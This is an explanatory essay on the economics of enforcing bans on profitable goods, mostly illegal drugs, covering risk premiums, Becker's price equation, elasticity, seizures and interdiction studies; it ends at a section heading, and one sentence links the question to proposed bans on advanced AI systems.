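# The economics of enforcing bans on profitable goods: risk, price and the cost of enforcement

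## How is a ban on a profitable good supposed to work?

A ban on a profitable good forbids people to make, sell or buy something that others will pay well for. Governments have banned alcohol, gambling and many drugs, and in each case much of the trade continued illegally. Enforcement makes that trade risky. Sellers charge more to make up for the risk, and buyers buy less at the higher price. Economists call this account "risks and prices", after a 1986 paper by the American drug policy scholars Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman.

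Cocaine is the usual example. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) reports that a gram costs barely $1 when it leaves Colombia and sells for over $100 on the streets of Chicago. The two prices are not fully comparable, because exporters sell multiple kilos at a time while street dealers sell fractions of a gram, and retailers of any good charge more than wholesalers, but the gap of about $99 still needs explaining.

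### Where the money goes

A supply chain is the steps between raw material and final buyer. For cocaine, farmers grow coca leaf and refiners turn it into powder. Smugglers carry the powder across borders, wholesalers split kilograms into ounces, and retailers sell it on the street. *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade* (Reuter, 1994) gives prices along this chain for 1992. The table below lists them per kilogram, and its last column is calculated from them.

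| Stage | Price per kilogram | Share of the final price added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coca leaf, Peru | $650 | 0.3% |
| Export, Colombia | $1,050 | 0.2% |
| Import, Miami | $23,000 | 12% |
| Wholesale by the kilogram, Chicago | $33,000 | 5% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Chicago | $52,000 | 10% |
| Retail, Chicago | $188,000 | 72% |

Growing and refining cost almost nothing. Smuggling multiplies the price by more than twenty but adds far fewer dollars than the last step in Chicago.

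Reuter explains the pattern by how much cocaine each person can spread a risk over. A pilot who demands $500,000 to fly in 250 kilograms adds only $2,000 to the cost of each kilogram. A street dealer sells only a few grams a week. If each quarter-gram sale carries a 1 in 3,000 chance of prison and a 1 in 70,000 chance of death, a mark-up of $10 a sale, or $40 a gram, seems reasonable. That is well below the $136 a gram that Reuter's own table shows between ounce and street sales, so the calculation is best read as an illustration of how risk raises prices. In a fuller breakdown for 1990, which Caulkins and Reuter reproduce, compensation for prison and physical danger makes up more than half of the total cost.

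The ban accounts for only part of the rise in cocaine's price from farm to street. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, Miron calculated the ratio of retail price to farm price for cocaine and several legal goods. The ratio was 262 for cocaine, between 126 and 148 for an espresso drink in a Boston coffee bar, 441 for a cup of hot chocolate, and 556 for beer in a bar. Sellers of legal goods also need transport, premises and staff, and they pay taxes that smugglers avoid.

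The key quantity for a ban is therefore the margin, the gap between what a buyer will pay for a unit and what it would cost to supply that unit legally. The legal cost can't be observed when a good has no ordinary legal market, and guesses at it vary widely. Miron's figures put the street price of cocaine at about 80 times the legal price if legal cocaine would resemble ground coffee from a grocer, but only about twice the legal price if it would resemble an espresso. He finds the espresso comparison more plausible because street cocaine is also sold in small, processed amounts, though he concedes that buying coffee differs in many ways from buying cocaine in a crack house.

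### Supply, demand and elasticity

In the textbook account of a market, the demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, and the supply curve gives the quantity sellers will offer. The market settles at the price where the two quantities match. When police lock up more dealers, those who remain will sell the same amount only at a higher price. The supply curve shifts up, the market price rises, and the quantity sold falls.

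How far the quantity falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. This number is nearly always negative. Economists ignore the minus sign and call demand elastic when the number is above one and inelastic when it is below one.

Suppose buyers in a town spend $100,000 a week on 1,000 grams at $100 a gram. Enforcement then raises the price by 10 per cent, to $110.

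| | Elastic demand (−1.5) | Inelastic demand (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quantity | −15% | −5% |
| Grams bought per week | 850 | 950 |
| Weekly spending | $93,500 | $104,500 |

Use falls in both columns, but when demand is inelastic, a policy intended to suppress the trade increases what buyers spend on it. Whether that matters depends on which harm the ban is meant to prevent. Overdose and dependence rise with consumption, while corruption, theft by users who need cash and violence between dealers rise with spending. For this reason, Caulkins and Reuter call elasticity perhaps the single most important parameter in judging supply control.

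Almost all serious studies, by Caulkins and Reuter's account, find that drug consumption responds to price, although estimates of the size vary with the method and the measure of use. This contradicts the once widespread belief that addicts could not cut down at all, which would make the elasticity zero and mean that a higher price would not reduce their use. For hard drugs the response is probably modest. *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) describes demand for them as relatively inelastic because heavy users dominate the market. Heavy users are also the least able to cut back, so a higher price most burdens those already at greatest risk.

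Street dealers like round prices such as $10 or $20 because they make sales quick. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, point out that even making change is a luxury for people who are trying to avoid detection. When supply tightens, a dealer may therefore keep charging $20 for a bag but dilute the drug in it. To account for this, researchers use the purity-adjusted price, which is the price per pure gram. A gram of powder that costs $100 and is half cocaine has a purity-adjusted price of $200. If dealers cut the purity to a quarter and still charge $100, the adjusted price doubles to $400. The UN's *World Drug Report 2026* found that cocaine had become both cheaper and purer, according to Jovem Pan's *Relatório da ONU aponta expansão do comércio global de cocaína e metanfetamina* (2026), which means that its purity-adjusted price fell by a larger percentage than its sticker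 price.

### Price, access and demand

Besides raising the price of a good, a ban can reduce use by making the good harder to find and by making people want it less.

Access to a good is distinct from its price, as the oil market shows. When oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, Caulkins and Reuter note, motorists could always buy petrol if they paid enough. During the 1973 embargo, some could not buy it at any price. Illegal markets seldom dry up so completely, but a buyer may have to spend an evening looking for a dealer, and price data don't record that time. Kleiman, Young and Caulkins, in a collection of papers on modelling drug markets, trace the time and effort of searching to conditions in the retail market and suggest that police can design enforcement to make flagrant dealing impractical. That might put off a curious newcomer far more than a regular user with a dealer's phone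 number. Caulkins and Reuter leave availability largely out of their review because so few data exist.

Weaker demand is even harder to attribute to the law. Some people avoid a good because it is illegal, and others fear what their family or employer would think. But a ban does not automatically create stigma. In the United States and parts of Europe, more than half of people in their twenties have tried cannabis, while fewer than 10 per cent have tried cocaine or heroin, according to figures that Aziani cites from Reuter. All of these drugs were illegal for decades, so the law alone can hardly explain the difference. Some of it is probably due to the greater harm that people associate with cocaine and heroin.

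Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to enforcement. The estimated number of chronic cocaine users in the United States fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, although the purity-adjusted price did not rise. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the long decline since the early 1990s mostly to an ageing generation of users who died or quit, while fewer new users started. The estimates rest on weak data, and analysts revised them repeatedly. They are still a good reason to be wary of crediting the police when use falls, or of concluding that enforcement did nothing when use rises.

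### From Becker to "Risks and Prices"

The economic treatment of enforcement goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Rather than look for what was peculiar about criminals, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. He wrote the expected benefit as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

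where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the person places on a given income. For somebody who is indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf: the gain minus the expected punishment.

Suppose a drug deal brings in $1,000, a conviction is as bad as losing $20,000, and one deal in fifty ends in conviction. The expected punishment is $400, which leaves $600. If the police double the chance of conviction, the expected punishment rises to $800 and leaves only $200. A dealer who could earn $300 in a legal job in the same time would then be better off taking the job.

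In this simple version, doubling the punishment would have the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Becker acknowledged that people with experience of the courts thought certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. His general formula also includes a term for all other influences on the decision to offend, such as legal wages and a person's willingness to break the law. Education that makes people more law-abiding would therefore reduce offences with no change in p or f. If the offence is buying the banned good, such education would work through the demand channel.

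The dealer in the example could quit or carry on, but in a market he can also charge more, and buyers may well pay it if his rivals face the same added risk. Reuter and Kleiman built their 1986 paper on this point, and Caulkins and Reuter describe it as the first systematic attempt to relate drug enforcement to prices. The paper's central comparison is between drug dealing and dangerous legal work. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar jobs in safer places, and a drug dealer likewise wants extra pay for the risk of being imprisoned, or of being robbed or shot by another criminal. The part of the price that covers these dangers is the risk premium. Much of what looks like enormous profit in the drug trade may be compensation for risk.

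### Why the evidence comes from drugs

Most tests of the model use illegal drugs, partly because the market is so large. Reuter and Caulkins judge it to be by far the largest illegal market in the United States, with retail sales of about $60 billion in 2000 and government spending on control of perhaps $40 billion a year. Worldwide, 331 million people, or 6.2 per cent of the population, used drugs in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Drugs also have price records, which other black markets mostly lack. Reuter and Caulkins' *Illegal “lemons”*, a study of price variation, uses 14 years of price and purity data from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

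The records are better than nothing, but sometimes only slightly. Miron suspects that they overstate what ordinary users pay, because agents may get worse deals. Figures for the size of the market deserve more suspicion. In the early 1970s officials put the number of heroin addicts in New York City at 200,000, each with a habit that cost $30 a day. That estimate stayed in circulation even though, as Aziani recounts, the addicts would have had to steal about ten times the value of all property reported stolen in the city to pay for those habits.

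Drugs are also an unusual good to generalise from. Many buyers are dependent on them, small quantities are worth a lot of money, and customers cannot tell what they contain. Lessons from one drug may not even apply to another. Aziani warns against predicting the effects of legal heroin or cocaine from the experience with cannabis, which was already easy to find and socially accepted when states legalised it. Not every illegal good carries a large price premium, either. Reuter and Caulkins observe that illegal bookmakers charge roughly what legal ones do. A forecast for another banned good has to start from that good's own margin, the real risk to its sellers and the alternatives open to its buyers.

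The same question applies to proposals to ban the most advanced AI systems, or autonomous AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction). Such systems could be very valuable to whoever runs them, and anyone willing to risk breaking the ban could still gain from them.

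## How does enforcement raise the price of a banned good?

Enforcement costs a supplier money in two ways. Police and customs officers seize goods, which the supplier has to replace, and people who work in the trade want extra pay for risking prison. When suppliers compete, the market price has to cover both costs, because suppliers who could not recover them would stop selling.

### Seizure as a tax

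Suppose the authorities seize a third of all drugs every year. Traffickers come to expect the loss and ship more. Caulkins and Reuter point out that they send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, since two-thirds of 1.5 is one. Users still get their kilogram, but they also pay for the half-kilogram that the authorities seized. Seizures therefore act much like a 50 per cent tax on what the trafficker had spent on the goods by the time he lost them, except that the government collects no revenue.

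The comparison with a tax works only for losses that suppliers expect. A steady rate of loss becomes an ordinary cost of business, like spoilage for a grocer. A surprise seizure instead leaves a gap in supply until somebody fills it.

### Paying for the risk of prison

Prison's effect on the price is harder to see, because no money changes hands when a judge passes sentence. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a dealer who faces a 50 per cent chance of a prison term and would agree to serve it for no less than $500,000. To run the risk, he wants half of that, $250,000, on top of the cost of his time and stock. The same reasoning explains why the miner earns more than a builder.

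Like the smuggling pilot's fee, this sum adds less to the price of each gram the more the dealer sells. It adds $25 per gram if he sells 10,000 grams while he runs the risk, but $250 if he sells 1,000. The same number of arrests therefore raises the price much more in a small market than in a large one. This is why the model depends on enforcement intensity, or effort per unit sold or per seller, rather than total effort.

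Nobody offers dealers such a bargain, and the sum would vary from person to person. Someone with a good job and young children might refuse a million dollars, while someone with neither might accept far less. The demands of dealers who are close to quitting set the price, because if the pay fell slightly they would leave, and the remaining dealers could not serve all the buyers.

### The price equation

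Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, combined lost goods and punishment in one equation:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

- P is the price that buyers pay per unit.
- c is what a unit would cost to supply if the good were legal and untaxed.
- A is avoidance spending, which is what an illegal supplier spends per unit to escape detection, including the cost of working inefficiently.
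- θ (the Greek letter theta) is the odds of being caught. If p is the probability that the authorities catch a unit and its supplier, then θ = p/(1 − p).
- F is the penalty, the money value of the punishment per unit caught, beyond the loss of the goods.

A supplier who ships one unit spends c + A on it and, with probability p, also suffers the penalty F, so his expected cost is c + A + pF. Only a fraction 1 − p of his units reach buyers, so each unit sold has to bring in (c + A + pF)/(1 − p). Writing this in terms of θ instead of p gives the equation above.

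The seizure example is a special case with no avoidance spending and no penalty beyond the lost goods. If the authorities catch a third of all units, they catch one for every two that get through, so θ is 0.5. The price is then 1.5c, which matches the 1.5 kilograms shipped for every kilogram consumed.

The prison example differs from the equation because its dealer keeps his extra pay even if he goes to prison. In the equation, a supplier who is caught sells nothing, so those who escape must earn enough to compensate for everybody's punishment. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, θ is 1, and each successful dealer would need $500,000 rather than $250,000.

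Becker and colleagues define avoidance spending broadly, to include all the extra costs of doing business outside the law, such as those of having no court to enforce a contract and of using slow methods because the police find them harder to monitor. Caulkins and Reuter observe that workers dilute and package cocaine by hand, although simple machines could do the job for a small fraction of the cost, as they do for sugar. Keeping a machine is too risky because the police might find it. Drug sellers also hold little stock where they sell, watch for police and need protection against robbers.

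Suppliers choose how much to spend on avoidance. A little more caution lowers the odds of being caught, and they keep adding to it until the last dollar saves no more than it costs. In symbols, they stop where

−(∂θ/∂A)(c + A + F) = 1 + θ

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar of avoidance prevents, which is the fall in the odds of being caught times everything the supplier loses when caught. The right side is the cost of that dollar per unit sold, which is slightly more than a dollar because the supplier also spends it on units that never arrive. A higher penalty, F, makes avoidance more worthwhile, so A rises. A tougher law therefore raises the price partly because suppliers spend more to evade it.

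### A worked case

Take a good that would cost $10 a unit to supply legally. Illegal suppliers spend another $30 a unit on avoidance, the authorities catch one unit in five, and the punishment is as bad for the supplier as losing $200 a unit. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the price is

P = (10 + 30) × 1.25 + 0.25 × 200 = 50 + 50 = $100

A batch of 100 units gives the same answer. The suppliers spend $4,000 on it, lose 20 units, and suffer punishments worth another $4,000. The 80 units that get through must bring in $8,000, or $100 each, to cover both amounts.

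The table splits this price into its parts. It also gives the price if the government doubles either the penalty or the chance of being caught, while avoidance spending stays the same.

| Part of the price | Starting case | Penalty doubled to $400 | Chance of being caught doubled to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cost, c | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Avoidance spending, A | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Replacing lost goods, θ(c + A) | $10 | $10 | $27 |
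| Expected punishment, θF | $50 | $100 | $133 |
| Price, P | $100 | $150 | $200 |

In the simple version of Becker's 1968 formula, doubling the punishment had the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Here, raising the chance of being caught increases the price more than raising the punishment by the same proportion, because suppliers also lose more goods and must recover their costs from the fewer units left. Both price increases in the table are upper limits, since suppliers would change their avoidance spending if that cost less than accepting the new risk.

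A more realistic example is a 10 per cent rise in the odds, from 0.25 to 0.275. The price then rises by only 6 per cent, to $106, because the $40 that suppliers spend on each unit does not depend on the odds. Becker and colleagues take the price elasticity of demand for drugs to be about −0.5, so consumption would fall by about 3 per cent. They also distinguish the odds from the effort needed to raise them. If the police have to increase their effort by 20 per cent to raise the odds by 10 per cent, that 20 per cent increase would reduce consumption by only about 3 per cent.

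These results assume that suppliers compete and that the cost of supplying each unit stays the same however many they sell. The first assumption is more controversial because drug markets are popularly thought to be run by cartels. The claim that these markets are generally competitive was new and disputed when Reuter and Kleiman wrote in 1986, but Caulkins and Reuter describe it as widely accepted by 2010. Inelastic demand is also evidence against a monopoly. A single seller facing an elasticity of −0.5 could earn more by raising the price and selling less, and would keep raising it until demand became elastic.

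### The cost of cocaine in 1990

The numbers in the worked case are invented. The most detailed source of real ones is *What Price Data Tell Us About Drug Markets* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1998), which breaks down the cost of cocaine in the United States in 1990.

| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
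| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

Compensation for the risk of prison and violence makes up 57 per cent of the cost. This understates the risk premium, because the cost of importing is also almost entirely compensation for risk. Caulkins and Reuter note that a courier company would have carried a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the way. Insurance and any duty on a legal cargo would hardly add thousands of dollars to a kilogram that cost less than $1,500 at export.

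The estimate for retail labour draws on a 1990 study by Reuter, MacCoun and Murphy of people who sold cocaine in Washington, DC. The median daily seller sold $3,600 worth of drugs a month, spent 66 hours doing it, and could earn $7 an hour in a legal job. The seller therefore gave up $462 in legal wages, or 13 per cent of $3,600, assuming a legal employer would have offered those 66 hours of work.

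The figure for physical risk comes from the same study, which estimated that compensation for violence made up about a third of the retail price of cocaine in Washington in the late 1980s. The national breakdown thus relies on data from one city, when the market was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. Caulkins and Reuter doubt that the figure holds for other periods. Violent crime in the United States fell markedly from the early 1990s, and the people in the cocaine market grew older. The share of people entering treatment for cocaine who were over 40 rose from 15 per cent in 1992 to 47 per cent in 2006. If dealers came to fear each other less, the price could have fallen without any change in policing, although hardly any data exist to test this.

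The estimated cost of prison risk depends on how long dealers spend in prison and how much money would compensate them for it. Prison records give a reasonable idea of the time, but the compensation is a judgement about how dealers feel, and it strongly affects the result. If dealers wanted half as much for each year in prison, the prison component would shrink from 24 to 12 per cent of the original total, and the cost of cocaine would fall by 12 per cent. The breakdown is good evidence that risk is a large part of the cost, but it is not precise enough to show that the prison share is 24 per cent rather than, say, 15.

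The two kinds of risk also respond differently to enforcement. The risk of prison depends directly on what the police and courts do. Violence mostly comes from other criminals, who rob and shoot dealers partly because dealers can't call the police. In the price equation, the risk of violence fits best under A, as a cost of working outside the law. A third of cocaine's price in 1990 may therefore have resulted from the ban but might not have risen much if the police had made more arrests.

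### Why dealers keep arriving

The suppliers in the worked case spend $40 on a unit and sell it for $100, but on average they gain nothing. Of 100 suppliers with one unit each, 80 make $60, while the other 20 each lose the $40 they spent and suffer a punishment worth $200. The gains and losses both total $4,800.

Competition keeps the average dealer's gain over other work near zero, after allowing for risk. If dealing paid better than the alternatives, more people would take it up and have to cut prices to find customers. Dealers would leave if it paid worse, and the price would recover. A high price can therefore persist for decades without making the typical dealer better off than he would be in a legal job.

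Much of the loss to suppliers is not financial. If the punishment is prison, the 100 suppliers spend $4,000 and take in $8,000, a cash return of 100 per cent. In a legal trade, inefficient firms lose money and close. Drug-dealing businesses almost never make a loss on paper, so nothing forces the inefficient ones out, a point Caulkins and Reuter credit to David Boyum's 1992 work. A new law that doubles the sentence for selling a kilogram may not change dealers' prices until they learn of it, which can take a long time.

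Averages also hide the difference between people who are caught and people who are not. In the example of the $500,000 prison term, every dealer asks for $250,000. Half collect the money and never go to prison, while the rest may collect it too but serve a term for which they would have wanted the full $500,000. Caulkins and Reuter worry about the effect on young people with few legal prospects, who can see the winners' money, while the losers are less visible because they are in prison.

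Harsher punishment raises the profits of suppliers who escape it. When the penalty in the worked case doubles, the price rises from $100 to as much as $150, and the profit per unit for a supplier who escapes rises from $60 to as much as $110. Becker and colleagues show that this holds generally, because the price rises by the average increase in cost, while suppliers who escape punishment bear less than the average. Consumption still falls because buyers pay more, but newcomers can now make a larger profit if they escape punishment.

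If newcomers pay more attention to the potential earnings than to the risk, too many of them will enter, and the price will settle below the level that would fully compensate them. Caulkins and Reuter consider this a real weakness of the original model. Psychologists and economists have repeatedly found that people misjudge probabilities and give too little weight to distant events, and drug dealing brings in money now, while punishment may come later or never. If a sentence rises from five years to ten, someone who barely thinks five years ahead will not ask for much more money. Caulkins and Reuter still expect the model to hold in the long run, as people learn whether dealing is worth it, but the adjustment may be slow.

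The best-known evidence on what dealers earn comes from the 1990s accounts of a Chicago gang, which Levitt and Venkatesh (2000) analyze in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*. The average dealer sold about $1,000 worth of drugs a month, in roughly two sales a day, and the "foot soldiers" who did the selling earned about $470 a month. Earnings across the gang were somewhat higher than members could have made in legal work, but not by enough to make up for the danger. Pay was very unequal, and Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that the main financial attraction was the chance of becoming rich later.

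These accounts fit the idea that ordinary dealers make little or nothing once the risk is counted, but they fit less well with the idea that dealers price risk carefully. A foot soldier's pay did not make up for the danger he faced, so he was either counting the chance of promotion as part of his wage or overestimating that chance, much as people do when they buy lottery tickets. The gang also fought repeated wars and sometimes sold drugs for less than it cost to supply them, and neither follows from an equation in which price equals cost. Levitt and Venkatesh doubt that economic motives alone can explain why people joined.

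*Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?* (Rodgers, 2017) found that people involved in dealing in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, earned far more than the median local wage. Rodgers attributes the contrast with Chicago partly to the local labour market and partly to a less centralised drug trade. High earnings do not by themselves refute the claim of zero expected profit, since they may be compensation for danger. But they are a good reason not to treat the Chicago foot soldier as the typical drug dealer.

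### How much of the price is due to the ban?

Miron accepts that prohibition raises drug prices but argues that earlier researchers exaggerated the effect. Many of them compared a drug's street price with the farm price of its raw material and attributed the difference to the ban. But legal goods also become much more expensive between farm and shop, as his figures for coffee and beer showed. He argues that researchers should instead compare the drug's price under prohibition with its price in a legal market that the government taxes and regulates like any other.

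His first method, comparison with coffee and other legal goods, gives very different answers for both cocaine and heroin depending on the good chosen. Street heroin costs 844 times as much as the opium in it. The ban therefore multiplies heroin's price by hundreds if legal heroin would be marked up over its raw material as much as ground coffee is, but only by about six if it would be marked up as much as an espresso.

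Ratios can also mislead in the other direction. A café's rent and wages add a few dollars to each cup, whatever the beans cost, so the ratio is huge when the ingredient is cheap. At Miron's prices, espresso sells for about $111 per pound of coffee, and cocaine sells for $122 a gram, or more than $55,000 a pound. Legal cocaine would need some processing and a shop to sell it in, but there is little reason to expect those costs to grow in proportion to the price of the leaf.

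His second method avoids this problem by using the price of cocaine that companies sell legally, as an anaesthetic and for research. In purchases of 100 grams, one company's legal cocaine cost about $49 a gram and black-market cocaine about $34. Comparing these prices directly would understate the effect of prohibition, because only one American company manufactured legal cocaine in bulk and it could charge a monopoly price. When a buyer asked for permission to import from Europe, the Drug Enforcement Administration found that foreign prices were 13 to 22 per cent of the domestic one. Miron therefore divided the legal price by 5.7, which gives a competitive price of just under $9 a gram. The black-market price is about four times that.

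The same approach involves more guesswork for heroin. No American pharmacy sells it, so he started from the price of tiny research samples, $4,680 a gram. He divided this by 10.9, the premium that the same supplier charged for research-grade morphine, and again by the 5.7 from the cocaine case. Street heroin cost about 19 times the resulting estimate. Either correction could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The cocaine figure is more reliable, but it compares 100-gram sales, and most of the mark-up on cocaine comes later, when dealers sell it by the gram.

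Miron explained why his estimates were lower than earlier ones by adding up the costs that illegal sellers avoid. Taxes took 26 per cent of national income in 1995. He estimated that environmental, safety and health rules had raised retail prices by about 10 per cent, and that advertising would take roughly another 10 per cent of revenue. Together with smaller costs such as minimum wages and permits, these make legal prices about twice what they would otherwise be.

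Miron then estimated what enforcement costs illegal sellers. He reckoned that enforcement roughly doubles wages, since gang employees earned at most $10 an hour and many also held minimum-wage jobs. The authorities seize about 3 per cent of the trade's capital each year and 25 to 30 per cent of the cocaine bound for the United States. Together these costs would multiply the price by two or three at most, about as much as the taxes and rules that sellers avoid would. Miron expects the full effect to be larger, because he left out bribes and the inefficiency of working in secret. The calculation also omits the prison time that the owners of drug businesses risk, because the wage figure covers employees and the charge for capital covers only seized assets.

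Miron's final estimate is that street cocaine costs two to four times what it would in a legal market, and heroin six to nineteen times. Earlier researchers had estimated ten to forty times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin. Miron's estimates still support the claim that bans make these drugs substantially more expensive, but the farm price is a poor guide to how much. On his figures, a gram of cocaine that sells for $100 on the street would cost $25 to $50 in a legal, taxed market. The ban would account for $50 to $75 of the street price, not the $99 implied by comparing it with the Colombian export price.

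## Why do seizures rarely reduce consumption?

When the authorities seize a shipment, the trafficker loses the cost of replacing the goods at that point on the route, which is usually far below what users would have paid. At 1992 prices, a tonne of cocaine cost about $1 million at export from Colombia, $23 million in Miami and $188 million on the streets of Chicago. If officials seize a tonne off the Colombian coast, the trafficker can buy another for $1 million, even though the officials may announce that they have kept $188 million worth of drugs from users. He also has to find a new boat and crew, and he may lose a few weeks. Users will not notice if other shipments arrive in the meantime.

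Traffickers can also absorb steady losses easily. Fortune (2025) quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that trafficking organisations already expect to lose about 5 per cent of their shipments. At the 1992 export price, replacing the lost cocaine adds about $55 to the cost of a kilogram that eventually sells for $188,000.

Traffickers lose more from a seizure of a given size the later it happens in the supply chain, but the biggest seizures tend to happen early, where cocaine is still cheap. Caulkins and Reuter put the cost of replacing cocaine and heroin at as little as 1 per cent of the retail price in source countries, and usually no more than 20 per cent where the drugs enter the country that consumes them. In Chicago in 1992, a kilogram of cocaine cost $52,000 by the time wholesalers were selling it in ounces. But by that stage the cocaine is split into thousands of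 small lots, and the police have to find each one separately.

### How much of a higher import price reaches users?

Interdiction, which means seizing drugs and arresting smugglers on the way to the market, raises the price of the drugs that get through. The effect on users depends on pass-through, which is how much of a price rise at one stage carries over to later stages. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a kilogram of heroin sells for $50,000 when it enters the United States at El Paso and for $500,000 in Chicago, in 200-milligram bags. Suppose tougher interdiction raises the import price by half, to $75,000.

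The additive model treats imported heroin as a raw material. If the wholesaler pays $25,000 more per kilogram, he charges $25,000 more. His customers do the same, and so on down to the street. The street price rises by slightly more than $25,000 per kilogram because dealers also have to replace heroin lost to theft and seizure.

Under the multiplicative model, a percentage rise in price at one stage leads to a similar percentage rise at every later stage, because many of a dealer's costs depend on what his stock is worth. Employees and rivals, for instance, are more tempted to steal a more valuable kilogram. If all of a dealer's costs rise by half, his price has to rise by half too.

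| | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Import price per kilogram | $50,000 → $75,000 | $50,000 → $75,000 |
| Retail price per kilogram | $500,000 → $525,000 | $500,000 → $750,000 |
| Rise at retail | 5% | 50% |

If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the same success at the border reduces heroin use by 2 or 3 per cent under the additive model and by roughly 20 per cent under the multiplicative one. Most studies of interdiction have assumed the additive model. Kleiman warned in *Modelling Drug Markets* (1991) that these studies would understate the benefits of interdiction if much of the cost of retail dealing is proportional to the wholesale price.

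Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fit the multiplicative model closely, since kilogram and retail prices kept a steady proportion to each other. But both prices were falling for most of that time, and something else may have lowered both. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that wholesalers and street dealers may both have become more efficient as the trade grew and crack markets developed. If so, the fall in the import price did not cause the fall in the retail price, and raising the import price would not necessarily raise the retail price.

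Farm prices support the additive model, at least near the source. Wide swings in the price of coca leaf in Peru have had little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles, and the same is true of Afghan opium and heroin in London. If percentage changes carried through the whole chain, doubling the price of the leaf would double the price of crack.

Pass-through may be additive among high-level wholesalers, where a gram is still fairly cheap, and multiplicative near the street. Caulkins and Reuter mention a 2004 analysis of heroin prices in the Eastern Hemisphere that fits this pattern. It is still unclear what happens to a rise in the import price, which has to pass through both kinds of market.

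### The RAND study of border interdiction

In the 1980s Congress considered putting the US military in charge of drug interdiction, and the Defense Department asked RAND, a research organisation, what more military help would achieve. The resulting report, *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), simulates smugglers who choose among eleven routes. They learn how dangerous a route is only from how many shipments the authorities catch on it, and then they move to safer routes. As a group they try to land a fixed quantity of drugs as cheaply as possible. They have to replace lost drugs and vehicles, train new crews, and pay crew members for the risk of prison. That pay rises faster than the risk.

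In the simulation, the authorities first intercepted 20 per cent of shipments. The researchers then raised the rate to 50 per cent on five of the eleven routes. Cocaine seizures rose by 58 per cent and smuggling costs by 38 per cent, but the cost of getting cocaine to the final user rose by only about 4 per cent. When they raised the rate on ten routes, smuggling costs rose by 70 per cent, but the cost of getting cocaine to the user still rose by less than 10 per cent.

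These results depend heavily on the additive model. Smuggling accounted for only about a tenth of cocaine's final price, so a 38 per cent rise in the cost of smuggling added about 4 per cent to that price. If the final price had risen in proportion to the import price, users would have paid far more. The simulation is therefore more informative about smugglers than about users, and even for smugglers the researchers had to estimate many inputs by judgement.

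In a second set of runs, users responded to higher prices and larger shipments pushed up the export price. Cocaine consumption fell by 15 per cent with five dangerous routes and by 25 per cent with ten. With an elasticity of −0.5, price rises of 4 and 10 per cent would reduce consumption by only 2 and 5 per cent, so these runs must involve either much larger price rises or much more responsive users. Even on the more optimistic figures, the authorities would have to make ten of eleven routes two and a half times as dangerous to cut consumption by a quarter.

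The effect on marijuana was larger, with consumption falling by 60 per cent when ten routes were dangerous. But the simulation did not include American growers, who in practice would have taken over some of the lost trade.

### How traffickers adapt

Caulkins and Reuter describe three large heroin seizures in 2000, all of which involved the same multinational organisation supplying Australia and Canada:

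- **January, Bangkok airport, 126 kilograms.** Nobody claims that this seizure affected either market, and the organisation kept operating.
- **September, Vancouver, about 100 kilograms.** Researchers compared the city's heroin market in the 30 days before and after the seizure and found no detectable change.
- **October, 357 kilograms.** The Vancouver investigation led Canadian police to a front company in Fiji. When the authorities broke up the company, the smugglers lost their method of concealment, the legitimate cargo they had hidden behind and some important helpers, as well as the heroin.

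Some observers, including the UN's drug office, say the October operation helped cause the Australian heroin shortage that followed, by leading Asian traffickers to look for easier markets. Others dispute this. If the operation did have that effect, breaking up the smuggling network probably mattered more than seizing the drugs, because a network takes longer to replace than a few hundred kilograms of heroin.

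Even losing a network may do little to reduce consumption in a large, established market, because other suppliers have spare capacity. A dealer whose rival disappears can ask his supplier for more, and that supplier can do the same. Caulkins and Reuter believe most dealers in an established market could quickly increase their sales this way.

Whole countries can also replace each other as suppliers. Over 25 years, four regions were in turn the main supplier of heroin to the United States. When Peru's coca production fell in the mid-1990s and Bolivia's fell a few years later, Colombian growers made up the difference. Marijuana smugglers moved from Mexico to Colombia in the late 1970s, after paraquat, a herbicide sprayed on Mexican crops, made users fear for their health. When US patrols then made the sea route from Colombia riskier, the trade seems to have shifted back towards Mexican and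 American growers.

Mejía (2014), in *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, describes more inventive adaptations, such as growers spraying molasses on their crops to keep herbicide out of the leaves and smugglers using catapults to throw sacks of drugs over the US–Mexican border. He argues that enforcement pushes growers and traffickers to improve their techniques. These methods add to avoidance spending, which helps keep the price up, but some of the cost comes only once because a smuggler who has found a better method can keep using it.

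### Why seizure totals are a poor measure of success

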